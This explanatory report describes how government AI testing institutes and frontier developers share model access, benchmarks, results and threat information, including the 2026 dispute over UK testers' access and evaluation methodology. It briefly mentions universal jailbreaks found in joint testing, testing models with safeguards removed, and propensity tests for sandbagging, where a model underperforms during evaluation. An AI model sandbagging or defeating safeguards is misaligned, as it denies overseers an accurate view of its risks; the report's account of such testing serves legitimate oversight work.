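# How national AI safety institutes and frontier developers share safety tests and benchmarks for high-risk domains

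## Who are the safety institutes and the developers, and why do they need each other?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, chiefly to find out whether they could help someone do severe harm. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, make these models and are known as frontier developers. No law in Britain or the United States requires them to show a model to an institute before releasing it. They do so under voluntary agreements, and the two sides also exchange test questions, software and findings, mostly about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

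### The institutes and their powers

Britain founded the first national institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The government housed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (both names are shortened here to UK AISI). *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by its director at the time, reports that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models and depends on their goodwill. Only legislation would change that.

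The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It stayed in NIST and kept its core mission, according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Then in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their vocabulary, an order that Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes, and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name is no claim about the models. Developers generally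 use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, whereas CAISSI applies it to the commercial systems already on sale. (Canada's institute also shortens its name to CAISI, which is a trap for anyone reading older documents.)

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate broader than testing for danger. The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors. The same small office that tests American companies' products also represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome to them.

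The US centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At the time, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

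Both bodies belong to an international network. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of December 2025, lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

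The members differ most in what they can force a company to do. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a tester. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company that refuses access. The institutes in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are more like Britain's in that they do research and testing while other authorities enforce the law.

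ABC News draws a comparison with American car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. CAISI's role is much more limited. It can test a model when the developer gives it access, but it has recently stopped publishing the results and has never had the power to prescribe standards.

### What each side has that the other lacks

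A public chatbot is poorly suited to safety testing because it will usually refuse a request such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and the refusal doesn't show how much the model knows. To find out, testers need access that only the developer can give. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, lists what they need: a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies where the public version would decline; the ability to switch protective filters on and off; and access to fine-tuning, meaning extra training on chosen tasks. Under the American agreements of May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may likewise hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

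Developers also know their models better than an institute can. Their engineers have worked with a model throughout its training, while an institute may get a few weeks. Developers know which prompts and tools get the best performance from it, what protections they plan for the public version, and how it scored on their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for regular technical talks before and during testing for this reason. After release, the developer's servers also record how people use the model, including attempts at misuse that the filters caught. UK AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind, from late 2025, does however include shared data access, though Beaumont does not specify what kind.

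All this applies to closed models, which run only on the company's machines. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an institute can download them and start testing without asking anyone. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, in the summer of 2026.

Governments' first contribution is knowledge of attackers. A model's high score on virology questions matters a great deal if ignorance of virology has been stopping would-be attackers, and much less if their main obstacle is getting materials or avoiding detection. To find out which is true, testers map the steps from a model's answer to an actual attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might follow them. Companies cannot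 buy that information. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but it works on methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are now working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

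Governments can also compare models across companies. A developer has full access to its own models but sees rivals' models only from outside, while an institute can run the same tests on everyone's. The AI Security Institute did this for cyberattack skills and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. No single company is well placed to measure this gap, but it matters for every closed developer's protections, because what a filter blocks today may be available in a freely downloadable model within about half a year.

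Finally, an institute offers a second opinion from someone with no product to sell. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* quotes Chris Fall, who had just taken charge of CAISI when it signed the May 2026 agreements, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Developers seem to agree, up to a point. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, though a company may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator. The testing has practical value too. By Beaumont's account, UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in joint work on biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are single tricks that defeat a model's protections across many harmful requests.

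An institute that depends on developers' goodwill is not fully independent. It has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests and with governments that can pressure those companies. In autumn 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s early access to new American models lapsed for 17 days at the White House's request. An institute's test also does not certify that a system is safe. AISI wrote that the science was too young for outside testers to give confident assurances of safety.

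### The words testers use

Suppose an agency wants to know how dangerous a new self-driving car might be. Any planned test it runs is an evaluation. If it tests every make of car on the same track under the same scoring rule, the track and the rule together are a benchmark. To find the car's true top speed, the testers charge the battery, fit good tyres and make several runs. This effort is called elicitation, and if they do too little of it, they will report a speed that is too low. A speed limiter is a safeguard. The agency will spend most of its time on high-risk domains such as the brakes and steering, where a fault can kill people, and hardly any on the radio.

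A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. High-risk domains are fields in which a model's help or failure could cause severe harm: cyberattacks, biological weapons and medical care.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting settings that control how varied the answers are, fine-tuning, and breaking the model's safeguards. It also uses scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it browse the web, handle files or query itself repeatedly. Even with all these methods, the institute thought it was far from being able to claim that it reached the highest level of performance a determined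 attacker might. Testers can overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Four kinds of test recur in this field, and they answer different questions.

A capability test measures what a model can do with as few safeguards as possible. UK AISI gives models sets of open-ended questions. A second model grades the answers against marking schemes written by experts, and human scores serve as a check on the grader. The institute also gives models tools and sets them "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. Domain experts then probe the model by hand.

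A safeguard test measures whether a model's safeguards hold when a skilled user tries to defeat them. Testers attack the version that the public will get and record which methods work. A model can score alarmingly high on capability tests and still be reasonable to release if its safeguards are strong, so institutes want access to the model both with and without them.

A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. For example, testers might check whether the model follows a rule when no one seems to be watching. They are especially interested in sandbagging, in which a model underperforms during the test, and UK AISI has been experimenting with ways to detect it.

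In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the uplift. This method comes closest to measuring what governments care about, which is whether a model makes an attacker more dangerous. However, it is slow and expensive, and because the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins, the result's value depends on how closely they resemble the real ones.

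Because nobody can run every test on every model, UK AISI has outlined a process with three rounds. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two on custom elicitation and some expert probing. Full expert teams, and possibly an uplift study, follow only if the second round also raises concern, and this may take several weeks. The first round is the weak point, because a model that wrongly passes it gets no further testing, and UK AISI considered it an open question how well the earlier rounds predict the results of later ones.

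### What passes between them

| What is shared | Usual direction | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Developer to institute | An unreleased model, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Test items | Institute to developer, sparingly | A published benchmark; most items stay private |
| Scoring rules | Institute to developer, in part | Enough detail to make a result credible |
| Software | Institute to everyone | Open-source testing tools |
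| Results | Both ways | Findings before release; the company's own scores in return |
| Threat information | Government to developer, narrowly | Advice on a specific danger |
| Staff | Into government, mostly | Recruitment, plus regular technical talks |

Institutes and developers share software most freely. UK AISI gives away Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, and another open tool, ControlArena. Governments, companies and academics use both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes have adopted Inspect, as have independent evaluators in the United States. Sharing a tool reveals no secrets and saves each tester from building the same basic software.

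By contrast, institutes have reason to withhold test items from developers. A company that has seen the questions may train on them, even by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's abilities. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, and it has looked for a level of disclosure that lets a company trust a result without learning the full method. NIST's new platform similarly grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported in July. Some test items are published, and some come from industry. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, as the first product of its partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

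Threat information is the hardest to share. If an institute discovers that a model can supply a missing step in building a weapon, then to get the problem fixed, someone has to tell the company which step. UK AISI was still working out how to disclose such findings when it wrote up its early lessons. Other knowledge reaches institutes through the people they hire and talk to. UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays, and much of what it knows about handling a new model still comes from conversations with the engineers who built it.

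## What do the agreements give each side, and who can withdraw?

Institutes and developers share models, findings and advice under a handful of short agreements. The US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) announced the first two on 29 August 2024, which were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do, and courts do not usually enforce it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release and would work with the company to measure and reduce risks.

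### The American terms

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* applies "renegotiated" to the deals with the three new companies, while MeriTalk applies it to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk is probably right, since those were the deals the centre had announced in 2024.

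The two announcements differ in what they promise and in what they leave out.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Safeguards | No mention | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified settings | No mention | The agreements allow for them |
| Who takes part | The institute | CAISI, joined by evaluators from across government |
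| Main aim | Safety research and reducing risks | National security, and a view of how the US stands against foreign rivals |
| Britain's role | Helps work out the advice to companies | No mention |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That number isn't comparable with UK AISI's count of more than 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations. Developers often provide models without safeguards, but NIST did not write that they must. NIST wrote only that the agreements support testing in classified environments, while Nextgov/FCW reported that the testing would take place there.

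The government learns early what the next models can do, and experts from several agencies share that knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Developers get feedback, a single point of contact in Washington and an outside check that they can cite. OpenAI, for instance, described its work with the American and British institutes as "an additional layer of validation" in a questionnaire in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It had given outside assessors early versions and launch candidates of its o3 model, and it reported some of their findings in the document it published with the model.

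Neither American announcement mentions a minimum period of access, a duty to publish results or a notice period for leaving. CAISI cannot delay a release because of a worrying test result. A developer can withdraw by not sending its next model, and outsiders might find out only by noticing that the company's release documents don't mention CAISI's testing.

### Britain's agreements

UK AISI tested models largely informally for two years before it signed its more recent agreements, with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. Microsoft signed with both governments that month. The Google DeepMind agreement is mainly about research, and adds shared data, joint publications and technical discussions to the testing the institute was already doing. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 to cooperate on evaluation methods.

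A research partnership may be harder to abandon than a promise of access, since both sides have staff working on it and papers to finish. But it does not require a company to send its next model by a particular date.

### What "access" can mean

An agreement that promises access could give evaluators a week with a chat interface or a month with the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to distinguish these kinds of access. It considers separately how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

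With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues also class access to a model without safeguards as black-box, because evaluators still see only what goes in and what comes out. This access is the most striking term in the American agreements, but it is the shallowest kind of pre-release access.

Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data and see its log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access exposes all of the internals, including the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (how its output would change if its weights changed slightly).

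Deeper access matters because an evaluator who only samples a model's answers can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no usable one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Log-probabilities let the evaluator estimate how likely a particular answer is without having to sample it. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that safety training has hidden, and white-box methods sometimes uncover dangerous abilities that prompting had not revealed.

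Deeper access also gives evaluators more to leak or misuse. A rival could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it for an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

A company can also give evaluators information about the training data, the tools and settings of the public version, the company's own test results and its safeguards. It can disclose any of these in little detail or in full. For test results, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no statement, such as the assurance OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A full disclosure would include the complete reports and transcripts. An evaluator could use them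 to see whether a low score came from a weak model, a weak test or safeguards left on by mistake.

Practice falls furthest short on time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators got about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI and Apollo Research got even less with Sonnet 4.5. A week barely covers the automated first round of UK AISI's process. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they have little time to build new tests, fix broken ones or repeat a surprising result.

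Longer windows also have drawbacks. Developers must assign staff to help, a release may slip, and the model may change so much over the 20 days that the evaluators end up testing a version the public never gets.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
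| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

The access levels don't cover how long evaluators have to run tests, though too little time limits the value of any access. An evaluator with full white-box access but only four working days will mostly run the tests that black-box access would have allowed.

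### Evaluators inside the company

Even AL3 describes outsiders examining a model, but some risks depend on what a developer does with its models internally, such as how closely it monitors the AI agents its staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the governance research institute GovAI, makes this the main argument for embedded assessors, who get roughly the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as an employee.

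METR had already tried something similar. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to include and is useful because it tells readers whether the missing parts matter without revealing them.

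In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. The next month Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, work with Anthropic on separate terms.

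OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under OpenAI's earlier practice, described in its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams instead applied their own methods to early versions of a model.

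Anthropic has given one team broad access, while OpenAI has given four teams narrower access. OpenAI's approach brings in more kinds of expertise, but an assessor who notices something odd outside their scope may not be able to pursue it. The right to request delays also matters, because a warning that appears after a model's release can still embarrass the company but comes too late to inform the public debate about whether to release it.

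SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to those at the companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. The criticism about revocable authority seems right, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, and a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. For now, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building this capacity.

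An evaluator without authority can still be useful if its departure would be visible. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. A developer could end such an arrangement at any time, but a missing quarterly report would make the withdrawal obvious. The government agreements have no comparable way of making a withdrawal visible.

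### September and October 2026: Washington goes first

Britain's access turned out to depend on a third party, the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. The company wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as quickly as it could.

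On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

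The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before partners got the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is partly reasonable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and a government would like to patch its own networks before many others have the same tool. But it is a weaker reason to shut out a close ally's testing institute, whose work might help with the patching.

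A senior official gave Politico a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Citing Politico, it adds that the companies did not object.

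On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the British government early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

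The two newspaper reports were published seventeen days apart. The actual gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the request became public. UK AISI could presumably use the models that went on general sale in the meantime, but only as a customer, with the usual refusals and filters.

Nobody broke a law or, as far as anyone has shown, an agreement. The White House made a request, and companies that depend on its goodwill for contracts and export permissions had strong reasons to go along. UK AISI had spent nearly three years building trust with the developers, but that didn't help against pressure from the developers' own government. In 2024, by contrast, the American institute planned to work out its advice to OpenAI and Anthropic with the British one.

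The request and its reversal were both informal. Britain has the same access as before and no new protection, so another official could make the same request next year.

### What the law adds

The EU has gone furthest. On top of the European Commission's legal powers, the code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, but the code doesn't define these standards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This reading is sensible, but it is not the Commission's, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to shift over time. Signatories owe this access to their outside evaluators in general, so the code gives UK AISI no special claim to a model.

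In the United States the main legal text is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its full text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), imposes duties on agencies and none on developers. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had to do two things. One was to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and for setting a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The other was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can

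- ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold,
- give it access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and
- help choose those partners, with an eye to protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. They are a maximum, whereas the EU code's 20 business days, about the same length of time, are a minimum. The order also puts the American government ahead of every other partner. The request about UK AISI applied the same idea to an ally.

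CAISI has only a minor role under the order, which doesn't mention the centre. The lead agencies consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The United States therefore has two tracks for testing, CAISI's agreements and a classified NSA process that covers only cyber capabilities.

The order also rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The exclusion limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

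The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still had not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The letter of refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked the companies to bypass UK AISI.

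Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the threshold is any good. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none, and considers the time and cost of an extra assessor manageable.

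The White House has also had an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX since September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

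Britain's Labour Party pledged in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2026, developers still had no legal duty to give UK AISI anything.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government powers that do not depend on a developer's consent, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the embedded model because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies,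 which could not dismiss them at will. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Consent or compulsion

One argument for voluntary access is that much of the help testers need is hard to require by statute, such as telling them which prompts get the best out of a model, what the engineers noticed during training, and which filter failed last month. A company under legal orders can comply by supplying only an interface and a few documents, and it may tell its regulator less because the regulator can block its product. Agreements also change faster than laws. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology, and 18 months is a long time to wait when developers release several models a year. Industry likes this arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place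 to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis".

Evaluators had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and short testing periods like this are one argument for making testing compulsory. A developer that allows a month of testing while its rivals allow a week loses three weeks of sales, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to keep testing short. Requiring the same testing period of every developer would remove that disadvantage. Voluntary testing also has a selection problem, because the developer with the most worrying model has the most to lose by submitting it. Finally, a legal right of access would free an institute from having to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

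But compulsory testing needs capable testers. With the American centre's present budget, a legal right to examine every frontier model would mostly create a backlog. If compulsory testing used a secret threshold and had no outside check on the NSA, it would have the flaws Liu describes and fewer ways to avoid them.

The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because a law could set minimum terms and leave the rest to voluntary agreements. It might guarantee 20 business days, a version of the model without safeguards and the right to publish a summary. Engineers could still share what lawmakers would not think to list. This seems the better arrangement, at least for countries whose institutes have the staff to use it.

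Even a legal minimum would have limits for Britain. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could not make the US government approve, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two might launch in Britain later or not at all. The EU has more leverage because its market is much larger. Still, a British testing law would have changed the choice that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in September 2026. Going along with the White House had no downside for them in Britain, but under such a law it would have meant acting illegally or delaying their British launches.

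## When do two testers' results mean the same thing?

Two testers may report different scores even when a law or an agreement gives them access to the same model. Suppose an institute gives a model 100 cyberattack tasks and reports that the model solved 48% of them, while the developer reports 56%. The developer may have written better prompts, let the model work for longer, used a more lenient grader or been lucky. Unless both sides record how they tested, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

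Such records are often missing. NIST has noted that in many evaluations of AI systems, testers do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The institutes responded jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members completed a guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document grew out of an earlier meeting in San Diego, whose conclusions appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It is intended for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model) and covers existing tests that a computer can score.

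### From a question to a score

Evaluators first need to decide what the test is for, because every later choice depends on it. To rank two models, they need tasks that only one of them can solve, but to find out whether a model could help a hacker, they need tasks that resemble hacking, even if every current model fails them.

Next the evaluator defines the construct, the ability under test. The definition has to be narrow enough to limit what anyone can claim from the score. "Biology" is too vague, while "answering graduate-level science questions" is about right. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately.

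A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice quiz about laboratory methods, for example, may measure recall well but troubleshooting badly. A high score would be poor evidence that the model could work out why an experiment failed. Two testers who both report "biology" scores may therefore have measured different abilities. The Network asks evaluators to explain how a test's tasks relate to the ability and to compare the test with similar ones. It also suggests human scores as a baseline, because without one a reader can't tell whether 10% is strong or weak.

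The evaluator then picks a benchmark, ideally after reading some of the questions instead of trusting the description. The evaluator also checks for saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If one model scores 97% and another 98% on 100 questions, their scores differ by a single question, and a mistake in the answer key could account for that. Another problem to check for is contamination, meaning that the model has already seen the questions during training. Benchmarks with private questions or answers are less likely to be contaminated.

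Evaluators who need automatic scoring tend to pick tasks that a machine can mark, and these may not be the tasks they care about. The Network therefore wants them to decide explicitly whether to automate, and to check the automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample.

The protocol comes next. It is the full set of procedures for choosing items, wording prompts, running the model and scoring its output. The Network distinguishes between scoring answers and generating them. Scoring should always be the same. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A strict grader rejects 5 of the correct answers and accepts 3 of the wrong ones, so it reports 48%. A lenient grader rejects 2 correct answers and accepts 8 wrong ones, so it reports 56%. Both graded the same answers, so the 8-point gap comes entirely from the grading.

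Whether evaluators can vary how a model generates its answers depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how two models respond to the same prompt must keep the prompt fixed. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, the prompts can differ, because a single prompt that suits one model and confuses the other is unfair, but both models should be held to the same standard.

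This freedom can make a comparison unfair in a different way. If a tester spends a week improving the prompts for one model and an hour on those for another, the results mostly reflect the difference in effort. The Network asks evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then see whether both models got similar treatment, but the guidance doesn't require equal effort.

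Elicitation is also where testers most easily fool themselves, because the best of twenty prompts will have done well partly by luck. Like UK AISI, the Network wants separate questions for tuning and scoring, and it recommends three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of about two to five questions, for a first look at how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
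- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the final run.

The split makes the final score less precise, because with 100 questions the score depends on only 20 to 30 of them. A score of 50% on 25 questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points on all 100. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can save many more for the final run. An evaluator with only a few dozen expert-written questions will get a score that is either biased or imprecise.

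Some settings that affect a score are easy to overlook. When several companies host the same open model, one may run a compressed version that performs worse or accepts only shorter documents. Answers can also vary between runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of how the host's computers group requests. Evaluators should record the host, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

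The Network recommends running small trials to catch bugs before a full test. It also recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of what the model received, what it produced and how the grader marked it, along with the versions of the model and the code. The guidance also endorses preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. With logs from both sides, the institute and the developer in the example could probably find the cause of their eight-point gap. There is less agreement about how to present results, and participants at the San Diego meeting did not settle how flexible a standard report template should be.

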